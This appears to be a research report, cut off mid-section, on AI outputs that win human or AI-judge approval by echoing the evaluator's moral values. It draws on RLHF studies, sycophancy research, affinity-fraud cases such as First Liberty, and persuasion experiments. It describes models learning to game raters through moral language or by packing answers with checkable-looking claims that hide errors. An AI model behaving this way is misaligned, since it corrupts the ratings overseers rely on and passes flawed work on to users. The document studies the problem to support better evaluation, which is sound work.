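# When AI outputs exploit an evaluator's own values to win approval

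## What does it mean for an output to exploit an evaluator's values?

Developers of AI language models rely heavily on human approval. People compare the models' answers, and developers train the models to produce more of what those people preferred. This works well for qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to write down, such as clarity or tact. But people also approve of things for reasons that have little to do with quality, such as shared values. In affinity fraud, for example, swindlers win trust by belonging, or seeming to belong, to the same church or community as their victims. Although a model doesn't belong to any such community, training could still teach it that answers in an evaluator's moral language get better marks than they deserve.

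In a hypothetical case, a city is deciding whether to give free bus passes to 40,000 low-income residents, and two AI-written memos recommend that it should. Both price a pass at $30 a month and give the yearly cost as $1.44 million, but the correct figure is $14.4 million. The memos differ only in their prose. One describes the scheme flatly, while the other adds that a decent city does not make anyone choose between the fare to work and a child's dinner. The person comparing the memos has volunteered at a food bank for years and shares that belief. She prefers the warmer memo and calls it more thoughtful, without checking the multiplication.

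An output exploits an evaluator's values when three conditions hold:

1. It expresses values that the evaluator holds.
2. That expression raises the evaluator's approval.
3. The expression has no bearing on the quality under judgement, or it distracts from a defect in it.

Checking the condition about approval requires comparing how the same rater judges the memo with and without its moral sentences. She may have missed the error in both versions. In that case the moral language didn't hide the error, but it still led her to prefer one of two equally bad memos, which is enough to meet the condition.

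The closest published match to this definition is a rule for identifying sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user when the facts or sound judgement call for something else. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls a response sycophantic only if the user gave some cue, the response moved towards it, and the move damaged the response's "epistemic integrity", meaning its grounding in fact, its scrutiny of premises and its willingness to correct. Warmth or agreement alone does not count. The bus memo is probably not sycophantic by this rule, because the rater gave the model no cue and the moral prose made the arithmetic no worse than it was in the flat version. The prose damaged her judgement of the memo, which the rule does not cover.

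### How a model learns from approval

Training usually begins with imitation. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage, supervised fine-tuning, as collecting instructions paired with good answers and adjusting the model until it is more likely to produce those answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, a separate model that gives a new answer a higher score if raters would probably have preferred it. They then adjust the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the raters' picks.

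Developers can also leave the language model unchanged, draw several answers to each prompt, and show only the one that the reward model scores highest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this "best-of-N" selection alongside RLHF because both push outputs towards those that the reward model scores highly. Optimisation pressure is the strength of that push.

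The data records which answer a rater chose, but not why. The food-bank volunteer's choice therefore looks the same as that of a rater who checked the sums. If enough raters share her preference, the reward model will score moral language above plain language. How much optimisation then amplifies that preference is a separate mathematical question.

Evaluators differ from one setting to another. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares three well-known collections of human judgements. On Chatbot Arena, an open platform, users vote between two models' responses. For HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses. In other settings, the evaluator may be an expert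 or an AI judge, which is a language model that scores outputs in place of a person.

A Chatbot Arena voter both asks the question and rates the answers, so whatever the question reveals about the asker's values also describes the evaluator. The HH-RLHF worker plays the asker's part too. When a stranger does the rating, mirroring the asker wins approval only if the rater shares the asker's values or thinks a good answer should respect them. This matters when interpreting the research because most studies of mirroring measure agreement with the asker. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that the role itself changes the choice, since an Arena voter may pick what they personally like, while a Community Alignment annotator may consider values more deliberately.

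### Three routes to a match

A model's output can come to match an evaluator's values if the model adapts to that person, drifts towards the values of its pool of raters, or reframes its advice without changing the substance. These three processes produce different patterns in data.

Adaptation starts from a value cue, which is anything in the prompt or context that reveals what somebody values, such as a declared party, a loaded word or a stored profile. To detect adaptation, a researcher asks the same question twice and changes only the cue. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) did this in *Framing the Narrative* with ten models and ten contentious topics, swapping pairs of terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The swap reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in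 4.2% for closed ones. A short biography that named the user as liberal or conservative also moved answers towards the user's side. As the researchers note, a contested term brings its own presuppositions, so part of the effect of swapping terms may be a response to a slightly different question.

In drift, the model's default answers move towards the values common among the people it learned from, without any cue from the asker. Every asker gets the same slanted answer, so drift can be detected by comparing a model before and after training, or copies trained on different pools of data, but not by comparing answers given to different askers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. It tested eleven training sets, with one group's share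 of the answers rising from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The trained models' answers shifted with the mixture and exaggerated it on questions covered in training, where a majority in the data became a bigger majority in the answers. On other questions, the lean was in the same direction but weaker. Having the models reason before answering removed much of the exaggeration, but the lean remained.

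These training sets came from survey majorities, so they show how a pool's values can get into a model, but no actual rater approved anything. A slant that resembles the rater pool may also come from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, before anyone rates anything, which is another reason for caution about blaming raters. Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' stances on 550 value-laden questions during training and found that the example answers caused most of the change. In one small Llama model, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 within the first tenth of supervised fine-tuning. Later training on standard preference data changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers built pairs that did differ in values, preference training could change the model's stances.

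Reframing changes the reasons given for a recommendation but not the recommendation itself, as in the bus memo, so an audit that recorded only each answer's conclusion would miss it. In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons (2022) gave older models such as GPT-3 a scenario, a fixed verdict (moral or immoral) and a political identity, then counted the moral vocabulary in their justifications. Prompts with a liberal identity mostly produced more words about care and fairness, and those with a conservative identity mostly produced more about authority, loyalty and sanctity. Of 60 combinations of model, dictionary and type of moral concern, 49 differed in the direction that research on human partisans predicts, and the 11 exceptions were all smaller than one percentage point.

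*VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a rewriter to reframe a finished answer to fit a target profile of values. Training rewards the rewriter both for matching the profile and for keeping the content. It raised measured content preservation from 0.23 to 0.87 (out of 1), but similarity to the target values only from 0.67 to 0.71, so the rewriter mostly learned to keep the content intact. The purpose is benign, since people from different cultures may want sound advice in familiar terms. But a rewriter that preserves content also preserves errors in the original answer, such as a dropped zero.

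These routes can combine. For example, a model may pick up on a cue and change only the reasons it gives. None of these traces is enough to establish exploitation without ratings, because outputs alone can show that a model expresses someone's values, but not that anyone approved more as a result.

### Exploitation, sycophancy and good service

Researchers define sycophancy differently. Shapira and colleagues define it as endorsing a false belief signalled in the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues broaden it to any inappropriate agreement, including agreement with moral judgements. *OP-Bench* (2026) uses "value-level sycophancy" for siding with the user in moral or social dilemmas regardless of context. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes agreement with wrong claims, agreement with correct claims, and praise. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, the agreement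 is sycophantic but involves no values, so it falls outside the definition of exploitation given here, even if the user rewards it. The bus memo is the reverse case, since it exploits values without sycophantic agreement. An answer can also be both, as when the model sides with the asker's politics against the evidence and the asker, who is also the rater, gives it a higher rating for doing so.

Much mirroring is neither. Anthropic found that its Claude models tend to mirror values that users express, such as "authenticity", but conceded that it could not tell from its data which cases were appropriate and which were "pure sycophancy". *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) points out that a model can personalise without being sycophantic, for instance by recognising a user's political views and still introducing other perspectives where appropriate. A few cases show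 how the three conditions distinguish these behaviours, and where the conditions are hard to apply.

A vegan asks for dinner recipes. Leaving out meat and dairy reflects the asker's values and will certainly raise approval, but it is legitimate because it is part of the task, and a recipe with butter would be a worse answer. The answer would exploit those values if it opened with a paragraph on animal suffering that moved the asker to give full marks to a recipe that left out the cooking time.

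Religious advice works in much the same way. Suppose a Muslim asker wants to buy a house without paying interest. A good answer takes the prohibition as given and compares the contracts that respect it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grading scheme sorts claims under seven labels, including valid, invalid, contested and "Religious or Value-Based". The model should engage respectfully with claims under that last label without validating or challenging them. But the faith does not determine what the contract costs. An answer that understated the price and used pious language to win approval for it would meet all three conditions. This case is easy because the price can be checked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their method does not extend to questions of advice, taste or values where no reference answer exists.

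Sometimes the rater's values are the standard. When a hospice charity asks its volunteers which of two leaflets better reflects the charity's ethos, they are meant to judge how well each leaflet matches their values, so there is nothing to exploit. The definition can be applied only when the quality being judged is stated, and in much real rating it is not. A rater told to pick the "more helpful" memo has to decide for herself whether moral seriousness is part of helpfulness. If it is, the warmer bus memo deserved some of its lead, although the wrong total should still have counted against it.

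When the quality being judged is sound reasoning, a practical check is to ask whether the score would stay the same if the reasoning "supported a different normative stance". *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) includes this question in its five-point rubric for logic and requires the judge to consider it before scoring. It is the right question, but the judge is the person least able to answer it, because their own values may already have influenced their judgment. Rewriting the answer to reflect other values and having comparable raters score it again would provide stronger evidence. The check would be a mistake for the hospice leaflets, where a different stance should change the score.

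The last case is an answer that praises rigour and is rigorous. It says that careful work means checking every step, and it has checked every step. A rater who values rigour marks it highly. If the mark is no higher than the checking deserved, nothing has gone wrong. But if the rater prefers it to an equally careful answer because of that statement, the conditions for exploitation are met, since a careless answer could include the same statement. That one rating does little harm. It matters more as training data, because the statement is much easier to produce than the checking.

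### Why intent is not required

The three conditions do not refer to what the model wants. In ordinary English, though, flattery implies a motive. The Cambridge dictionary entry cited in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), for example, describes insincere praise of powerful people, usually to gain some advantage. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) trace the word "sycophancy" to people in ancient Athens who brought false accusations for personal gain, and they object that it assumes a human sort of agency. They prefer "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" when nobody has measured how people perceive the behaviour, which none of the studies they reviewed had done. "Exploit" is open to the same objection, but this report uses it without implying intent, as in "water exploits a crack".

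An output can exploit an evaluator's values even if the model that wrote it was not aiming at anyone. In best-of-N selection, for example, a model might write sixteen bus memos, a few of which happen to use the language of fairness. A reward model trained on like-minded raters scores those few highest, and the developer's software shows the top one. The rater gets a memo in her own moral language, though the writing model's parameters have not changed. Shapira and colleagues make the general claim that optimisation can amplify such a bias but does not create it, and that the bias comes from the learned reward, which reflects the raters' comparisons. Simmons added a footnote saying that he made no claim of communicative intent.

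Leaving intent out of the definition omits information that would help predict how a model will respond to a new safeguard. A fraudster who means to deceive will change his story when the victim grows suspicious, whereas a habit left over from training may fail once the evaluators change. But we don't need to know the model's intent to decide whether the rater's values led her to approve a bad memo.

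## How does affinity fraud work, and who falls for it?

Affinity fraud targets an identifiable group, such as a church, an immigrant community or a profession, usually with an investment scheme. Many are Ponzi schemes, in which the promoter pays earlier investors with later investors' money and calls it profit. Victims hand over their savings without checking the promoter's claims, much as the food-bank volunteer, with less at stake, approved a memo without checking its sums. These fraud cases are useful to study because a court has often established what a check would have found.

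### From membership to money

The *Investor Alert* on affinity fraud from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes how the fraud usually works. The promoter belongs to the group or pretends to. He then wins over a respected member, often a religious or community leader, who recommends the investment to the others. The leader may believe the investment is genuine and lose money too.

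An outsider can also buy endorsements with the scheme's money. New Mexico's Regulation and Licensing Department (NMRLD, 2026) warns of promoters who sell to a few prominent members of a group, pay them a quick return, and then use their names to pitch to the rest. Those early investors can truthfully say that the investment paid them.

The pitch appeals to what the group cares about. In one case on the SEC's list, a promoter who targeted mainly African-American churchgoers told them their money would support small businesses such as a laundry or a juice bar, and promised returns of 12 to 20% a year.

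After that, members do much of the selling. Rantala (2016) studied a large Ponzi scheme that people could join only if an existing member invited them. The number of people each investor invited roughly followed a power law, with most bringing in few or none and a handful bringing in a great many. This let the scheme spread quickly even though the average investor invited hardly anyone. Ties other than shared values can work this way too. Using police data on a Chinese Ponzi scheme, Huang, Li and colleagues (2021) found that older investors were more likely to have been recruited by other older investors, and women by other women.

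Promoters discourage outside checks by asking for secrecy, hurrying people and putting little in writing. The group's loyalty also helps them, because victims often try to settle matters internally. The SEC notes that victims may not want to embarrass the group, especially if a leader is involved. *Mechanisms of Affinity Fraud Victimization* (Dearden, Jasperson and Miller, 2024) cites a case with losses of over $12 million in which the promoter confessed and pleaded guilty. According to the prosecutor, some of his investors still believed he would someday develop a trading platform and pay everyone back.

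### The First Liberty case

Edwin Brant Frost IV ran First Liberty Building & Loan in Newnan, Georgia. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Newnan Businessman Sentenced for over $76 Million Ponzi Scheme* (2026), he presented it as a politically conservative, Christian lender that helped small businesses. He said investors' money would go into short-term "bridge" loans and earn 8 to 18% a year. Sicurella and Yamanouchi (2026) report in *First Liberty founder Brant Frost IV sentenced to 15 years in prison* that the company described its investments as part of a "patriot economy". It also advertised on the shows of well-known conservative hosts.

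By 2021 many borrowers had defaulted, and First Liberty could no longer cover its interest payments. Frost paid existing investors with new investors' money and told them the business was doing well. The company shut down in June 2025. Frost pleaded guilty to wire fraud the following May, and in October 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison and ordered him to repay $76,454,374.39 (White-Stevens, 2026, *Brant Frost IV Sentenced to 15 Years, $76.4 Million Restitution*). More than 300 people lost money. The SEC's *Edwin Brant Frost IV and First Liberty Building & Loan LLC* (2025) puts the fraud at $140 million, apparently because that figure includes all the money investors paid in, even what they got back.

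*Republican elite in Georgia still roiled by collapse* (Amy, 2026) lists Alabama's state auditor and a company run by a former chairman of the Georgia Republican Party among the victims. A retired business owner who lost $750,000 had been using the income to fund Christian missions and called it "God's money".

Regular payments did as much as the politics to keep people invested. Torpy (2026), in *Day of reckoning comes for financier who fleeced the flock*, describes a 74-year-old who invested $316,000 in February 2025, received a few monthly interest payments, and added $700,000 at the end of May, a month before the collapse. The payments must have looked to him like proof that the loans were sound, but a Ponzi scheme makes the same payments as an honest lender until the money runs out.

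Frost's investors may well have been right about his values, even though they were wrong about the loans. He had spent decades in conservative politics, and by Torpy's account he ran the business successfully for decades before the loans went bad. More than 80 letters asked the judge for leniency, and his supporters filled half the courtroom. The judge accepted that Frost was a religious man who had done many good works, but still found that he had used a "conjunction of faith and politics" to defraud people.

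### Who falls for it?

Kieffer and Mottola (2018) estimate that about one in ten investors will fall victim to investment fraud at some point. Fraudsters approach older people more often, but once the researchers controlled for that, older people were no more likely to become victims. Similarly, a religious community can have many victims because its members are easier to persuade or because more fraudsters approach them.

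Dearden and colleagues tried to measure persuasion directly by asking 1,030 US adults in spring 2020 which of two men they would rather invest with. Jim was a stranger, a stockbroker with a finance degree who expected returns of about 6% a year. Andrew went to the respondent's own church, where he was well respected and other members were already investing with him. He gave no educational background and estimated that his trading software would return 50 to 300% a year. Andrew was chosen by 373 respondents (36.2%).

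More religious respondents chose Andrew more often. Each extra point on the 21-point religiosity scale raised the odds of choosing him by about 4%, so the odds were a little over twice as high at the top of the scale as at the bottom. But religiosity is a poor predictor of any one person's choice. A model that combined it with general trust in people and belief in a just world (that people get what they deserve) predicted individual choices barely better than the overall percentages did. Neither trust nor just-world belief had a statistically significant effect, although the abstract lists trust as a weaker correlate. Older respondents chose Andrew less often.

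The survey can't show that the shared church made the difference. Everyone saw the same two offers, and Andrew's promised at least eight times Jim's return, so some people may have picked him for the money. Respondents who had no church also had to imagine one. Experiments on value-matched messages are a better test because they can keep the offer the same and change only the appeal.

In *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?*, Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues (2015) coded 376 schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. The SEC's documents mentioned family or friends among the victims in 10.6% of cases, a shared religion in 10.4%, a shared ethnicity in 7.2%, and clients from a legitimate business in 1%. The median scheme raised $14.7 million from 150 investors and lasted about three years.

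Deason and colleagues also say that 46% of the schemes involved an affinity link or elderly victims. This must be too high, because they added up their categories, including 17% for the elderly, and so counted some schemes twice. Without the elderly, the categories add up to 29.2%, so at most that share of the schemes had a recorded affinity link.

Each additional kind of affinity link was associated with a scheme lasting about 20% longer, while schemes that used mass media were about 40% shorter. The abstract also ties affinity to the amount raised and the promoter's cut, but neither relationship was statistically significant.

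The sample includes only schemes that the SEC caught. If close communities report fraud less often, as the SEC believes, affinity frauds are more likely than other frauds to be missing from the sample, and their true share could be higher. Slow reporting could also explain why the affinity schemes lasted longer, even if investors trusted their promoters no more than investors in other schemes did. The sample also contains no honest investments, so we can't use it to tell whether an offer from a fellow churchgoer is riskier than one from a stranger.

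Geographic comparisons are also inconclusive. Stacie Bosley, a fraud researcher at Hamline University, told Religion Unplugged that counties with more religious adherents tend to have more fraud, for reasons that remain unclear (*Mormons (And People Of Faith In General) More Likely To Be Fraud Victims*). But in Deason and colleagues' main comparison of US states, those with more adherents had fewer Ponzi schemes, after adjusting for population and other differences.

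### How shared values replace checking

Members of a close community have decent reasons to trust each other. They know one another's history, and a cheat risks losing friends as well as customers. In *The optics of fraud*, Perri and Brody (2012) argue that a shared affiliation makes a promoter look credible and makes due diligence, the checks normally done before investing, seem less necessary. They also blame "projection bias", in which victims judge the promoter by themselves, so honest people expect honesty from somebody who resembles them. The paper relies on published articles and has no new data, and its description of predators without a conscience fits some offenders better than it fits Frost.

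Whether shared values are evidence of honesty depends on how often dishonest people display them. Suppose that 10 in every 100 promoters are crooks, and that 60% of the honest promoters but only 6% of the crooks are active in a church. Then only about 1% of churchgoing promoters are crooks, so members have good reason to worry less about them. If crooks notice this and start going to church at the same rate as honest promoters, 10% of churchgoing promoters will be crooks, the same as among promoters in general, and membership will no longer be evidence of honesty. If 90% of the crooks join, the figure rises to 14%, making a churchgoing promoter more likely to be a crook than the average promoter.

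Attending services and learning the vocabulary takes a crook little effort compared with what he can steal. Frost's case shows that a signal can also fail when it is real and takes great effort to send. Decades of shared commitment are good evidence of a man's politics, but they do little to show that his borrowers are repaying their loans.

Vouching also makes one opinion look like several. If five friends recommend an investment and all five relied on the same deacon, the investor has heard only the deacon's judgement, and the deacon may not have checked anything.

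Trust can then spread to people outside the community. Blois and Ryan (2013), in *Affinity fraud and trust within financial markets*, explain this with Relational Models Theory, which distinguishes the kinds of relationship people have. Members of a community share things without keeping accounts, whereas buyers and sellers in a market compare terms. Blois and Ryan argue that trust builds in the communal relationship and carries over into the impersonal one, especially where some people take part in both. Bernard Madoff's early clients, for example, included family, friends and wealthy Jewish investors, and by the time his fraud collapsed in 2008, fifteen "feeder" funds were collecting money for it. The argument is plausible, but Blois and Ryan based it on published articles and did not measure how much trust carries over.

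### What protects investors?

Official advice is meant to restore the checks that investors skip out of trust. The SEC's *Stopping Affinity Fraud in Your Community* (2023) tells investors to rely on independent information instead of a friend's judgement, to look up the promoter's licence and the investment's registration, and to read the disclosure documents. NMRLD recommends asking an accountant, lawyer or financial planner from outside the group. Audits and independent custody, in which a separate firm holds the assets, also provide outside checks.

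A check on a promoter's claims has to rely on evidence the promoter can't falsify. The SEC alleged falsified documents or asset values in 57% of the schemes that Deason and colleagues studied, and falsely audited statements in 13%. Those promoters could have given false paperwork to any investor who asked for it.

Someone also has to do the checking. After First Liberty collapsed, Georgia legislators blamed the state's securities regulators for missing it. According to Amy, one regulator replied that such frauds are hard to detect because they "are schemes that pay". Blois and Ryan suggest that investors review the relationship formally and regularly, and calculate how far a partner can depart from their expectations before they pull out. This at least makes checking routine, so investors can do it without accusing a friend.

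There is much less evidence that education or warnings work. The SEC's brochure includes no test of whether its readers lose less money. A churchgoer can also accept a warning that swindlers target churches and still be certain that the man in the next pew isn't one. In Deason and colleagues' data, states with more journalists had fewer Ponzi schemes, which is the closest the data come to showing that outside scrutiny helps. But the link was statistically weak, and those states may differ in other ways.

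### What carries over to rating AI outputs

A rater who takes moral seriousness as a sign of careful work is much like the investor who meets a churchgoing promoter. Moral seriousness is evidence of care only if careless answers show it less often. Approval training could weaken that evidence by teaching models to put moral language into good and bad answers alike. As with the deacon, a thousand raters who liked the bus memo and skipped the multiplication provide no more evidence about the total than one such rater. A check that doesn't depend on their approval would help, which is the idea behind evaluation designs that resemble audits.

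The analogy between affinity fraud and AI outputs is weaker on motive. A fraudster chooses which group to exploit, such as a church, whereas training reinforces whatever earned approval. Secrecy and pressure to decide quickly are warning signs of fraud because the swindler has something to hide. A model that learned moral language from its ratings may show neither sign, so their absence shouldn't reassure evaluators.

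A rater also has no savings at stake. That removes greed, which may have been part of Andrew's appeal, and most of the shame that keeps victims quiet, but it also removes the best reason to check. The man who lost $750,000 found out that he had been wrong, but a rater who approves a bad total will probably never hear about it, and the harm falls on whoever uses the memo. Ponzi schemes are exposed when they eventually run out of money, but nothing similar exposes a bad rating.

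A habit that one model learned from its raters can also turn up in conversations with millions of people, whereas First Liberty took in about 300 investors over roughly a decade. But a model is much easier to test than a promoter. Researchers can reword its advice in different moral language, have it rated again, and retrain the model if the scores change. Nobody could have gone back to First Liberty's investors and offered them the same notes from a lender with no religion or politics.

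## Does matching a message to people's values change their judgement?

Wording a message in terms of the audience's own values, known as value matching, makes it modestly more persuasive on average. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s by recommending the same thing to comparable people in different ways, such as presenting volunteering as a chance to make contacts or as a chance to help society, and measuring which version persuades whom. A matched message has its largest advantage over one that clashes with the audience's values. When AI models tailor their arguments, the gain in persuasiveness has mostly been much smaller.

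Most of these experiments asked people for their opinion of a product or policy. Fewer studies have measured how people judge the message itself, as the food-bank volunteer did with the memo.

### The average effect

Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, pooled 702 experiments with 206,482 participants and found an average correlation of r = .20 (95% confidence interval .18 to .22). With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person who saw the matched message would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person who saw the comparison message about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if matching made no difference.

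The average covers matching to people's goals and needs as well as their values. It also includes matching to the purpose of a product, as when an advertiser promotes chocolate for its taste and granola bars for their nutrition. Matching to a person's characteristics had an average effect of .17, compared with .22 for matching to the product or situation. The estimate was lowest, at .14, when experimenters guessed people's motives from something like nationality, although this wasn't reliably different from the .17 they found when they measured motives directly. The effect of a memo written in its reader's moral language is probably towards the lower end of this range.

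The comparison message matters more. Against messages that conflicted with people's motivations, the matched message had an advantage of .30, or about a 67% chance of being the more persuasive of the two. Against generic messages, the advantage was .17, or about a 60% chance. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues expected this pattern because a conflicting message can provoke active resistance, while a generic one is usually written to suit the average person and so already matches many readers. They treat the evidence as preliminary because it comes from comparing different experiments, which may also differ in other ways.

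If this pattern also holds for ratings, the size of an answer's advantage will depend on its rival. Against a flat rival, the volunteer's values should give the warm bus memo only a modest lead. The lead should be wider if the rival argued for the passes in language she disliked, such as keeping the poor out of sight. A developer can't tell from the rater's choice whether she preferred an answer because it matched her values or because the other clashed with them.

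The effects also varied widely around this average. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues estimated that about half of all matching effects would be .20 or higher, but that about one in ten would be −.20 or lower, where the matched message did clearly worse. Most of the experiments (64%) used students. Effects were larger for short messages and for people who saw the message only once.

### Arguing from the other side's values

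Moral reframing is value matching that appeals to an audience's moral values, usually to argue for something the audience tends to oppose. Much of the research relies on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In surveys, American liberals put more weight than conservatives on care and fairness, and less on the other three.

In one experiment, 306 Americans each read one of two versions of a short article in favour of high military spending. The argument in one version was based on loyalty and authority: the military unites the country and makes it the greatest in the world. The argument in the other was based on fairness: the military lets disadvantaged people overcome poverty and reach equal standing. Liberals who read the fairness version supported military spending about half a point more on a five-point scale than liberals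 who read the loyalty version. Conservatives' support was about the same either way.

The fairness version also convinced liberals that the military reduces inequality, which partly explains why it worked. This complicates the comparison with exploitation. If the military does help poor recruits, the article gave liberals a relevant reason that the other version left out, and they were right to consider it. By contrast, the sentence about a child's dinner in the bus memo may be a reason to support the scheme, but it doesn't help the rater judge whether $1.44 million is the right total. Persuasion experiments rarely separate these two cases, because they usually change the reasons along with the moral language.

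A companion experiment included a control group that read an article on the history of skiing instead of an argument. Conservatives who read that same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans supported same-sex marriage more than those who read either the skiing article or a standard argument about equal rights. So the matched argument increased support rather than only avoiding a backlash.

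People seldom match their arguments to their audience's values without help. Researchers asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and offered entry to a $50 prize draw for effective arguments. Only 9% used a value that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals do, and about a third contradicted such a value.

The technique can also change how people judge a person. In *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, Voelkel and Feinberg tested messages against Donald Trump during the 2016 presidential election. Conservatives supported him less after reading a message based on loyalty than after reading a different argument against him. But the message was about Trump, so the result doesn't show whether readers trusted its writer more.

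*Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* reports a field experiment with 52 canvassers for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England and 1,034 voters. The canvassers listened for the values each voter expressed and fitted their appeals to those values. The conversations had large effects on voters' interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they changed views on policy. An earlier study found that long canvassing conversations did not change attitudes to abortion. This contrast suggests that tailoring helped, but the two studies may have differed in other ways.

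*Framing Morality*, a systematic review of 57 randomised experiments, found that moral appeals worked best when they fitted the audience's values. In some experiments, though, appeals with no moral content did as well or better, especially on issues that people didn't see as moral. Moral appeals sometimes backfired with people who knew little about the issue or were ideologically opposed.

### When the guess is wrong

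*Green and Good?* (2024) tested matching with a separate message for each of the five moral foundations. First, 715 US adults filled in a questionnaire about their moral concerns. They then read a plain statement about human-caused climate change, either alone or followed by an argument based on one of the foundations. Matching the argument to a reader's concerns made no difference to their support for climate policies.

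Matching did affect what participants thought of the message itself. They rated it on six qualities, including whether it was convincing, informative and worth remembering. People who cared little about loyalty to their group gave the loyalty message lower marks than the plain statement received, and the same was true of the care message among people who valued care less. But people who held these values strongly did not rate the matching message reliably higher than the plain one. Messages based on the other three moral foundations showed no such pattern. Most participants already supported climate policies and gave the messages good marks, which left limited room for improvement.

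Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, suggest that some earlier research matched messages to the wrong values. In three climate experiments with 3,455 people in total, they compared messages fitted to each person's actual top moral value with messages based on assumptions about that person. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Messages that matched a person's actual top value modestly increased outcomes such as climate concern and policy support across the political spectrum. Messages that assumed the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

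This finding makes the usual explanation of moral reframing less certain. If most conservatives value care above all, an argument from purity shouldn't beat one from care just because it matches their values better. It may work because it sounds like something their own side would say, which would make it more like affinity fraud than an appeal to what they privately believe. It may also work because it is less familiar. In the military experiment, however, novelty no longer explained the effect once the researchers accounted for the belief that the military promotes fairness.

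It also affects what a model can gain by mirroring values. Simmons's older models used the language of authority and sanctity when given a conservative identity. A model that answered real conservatives this way would often misjudge their values, and some of them would like its answers less. Language about care is safer because it matches the top value of most people on both sides. A model could pick up the habit of using it from almost any pool of raters, without learning to recognise who is asking.

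### AI models that tailor their arguments

An AI model can easily write a different argument for every reader, so many people expected tailoring to make it unusually persuasive. For some time there was little evidence either way. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study with explicitly personalised messages.

The largest test so far is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about a political issue, for about nine minutes on average. They gave their opinion before and after on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation:

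- They put the person's initial opinion, and the reasons given for it, into the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on earlier conversations that included such information along with details like age, gender and party.
- They trained a reward model on the same information to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than one point. Models that were told only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinions by 8.34 points.

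Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models different instructions about how to argue. Models told to use moral reframing persuaded people less than models given the plain instruction. Models told to provide facts and evidence were the most persuasive, by 2.29 points over the plain instruction. With that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and it made fewer than ten under the others. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

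These claims were not always true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A reader can take a large number of facts as a sign of careful work, just as the volunteer took moral seriousness as one. Filling an answer with facts could therefore also win it approval it hasn't earned, though without appealing to anyone's values.

Some experiments appear to show much bigger benefits from tailoring. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes the benefit as a matter of consensus and cites an experiment in which a persuader with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than one without it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) says that in what appears to be the same experiment, GPT-4 with demographic information outperformed human debaters. If that is the right comparison, the 81.2% combines the benefit of the data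 with the benefit of using GPT-4 instead of a human. It is also smaller than the average effect reported by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, r = .20, which is equivalent to an increase in the odds of about 108%.

Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, came closer to testing moral values. They measured the moral foundations of US adults and had GPT-4o use the results to argue for transgender rights in a conversation of about six exchanges. A control group had no conversation. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure, but a week later most of the gain had disappeared or was too uncertain to detect. In the conversation group, 12.2% of people dropped out, compared with 1.5% in the control group, so even the immediate effects are somewhat uncertain.

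The experiment had no group that received a generic conversation, so it can't separate the effect of matching from the effect of talking to a persuasive chatbot. The transcripts offer some indirect evidence. Participants whose top two values were also the top two in the chatbot's arguments warmed to transgender people by about 4.8 points more, on a 100-point scale, than participants with no overlap. The researchers adjusted for political ideology, initial feelings and engagement in the conversation, but they did not assign the degree of matching at random, so people who were easier to persuade may also have been easier to match.

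GPT-4o was also not very good at matching its messages to participants' values, despite its instructions. Fairness was its main theme in about nine out of ten chats, whatever the participant valued most. It used both of the participant's top two values in 36% of chats and neither in 16%. It did give somewhat more weight to loyalty, authority and purity when the participant scored higher on them.

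### Why the results differ

The gap between the two literatures is large. If we assume that opinions on Hackenburg and colleagues' scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an extra 0.43 points means that someone who got a personalised conversation would be more persuaded than someone who got an unpersonalised one about 50.5% of the time. The figure for generic comparisons in the older experiments is about 60%.

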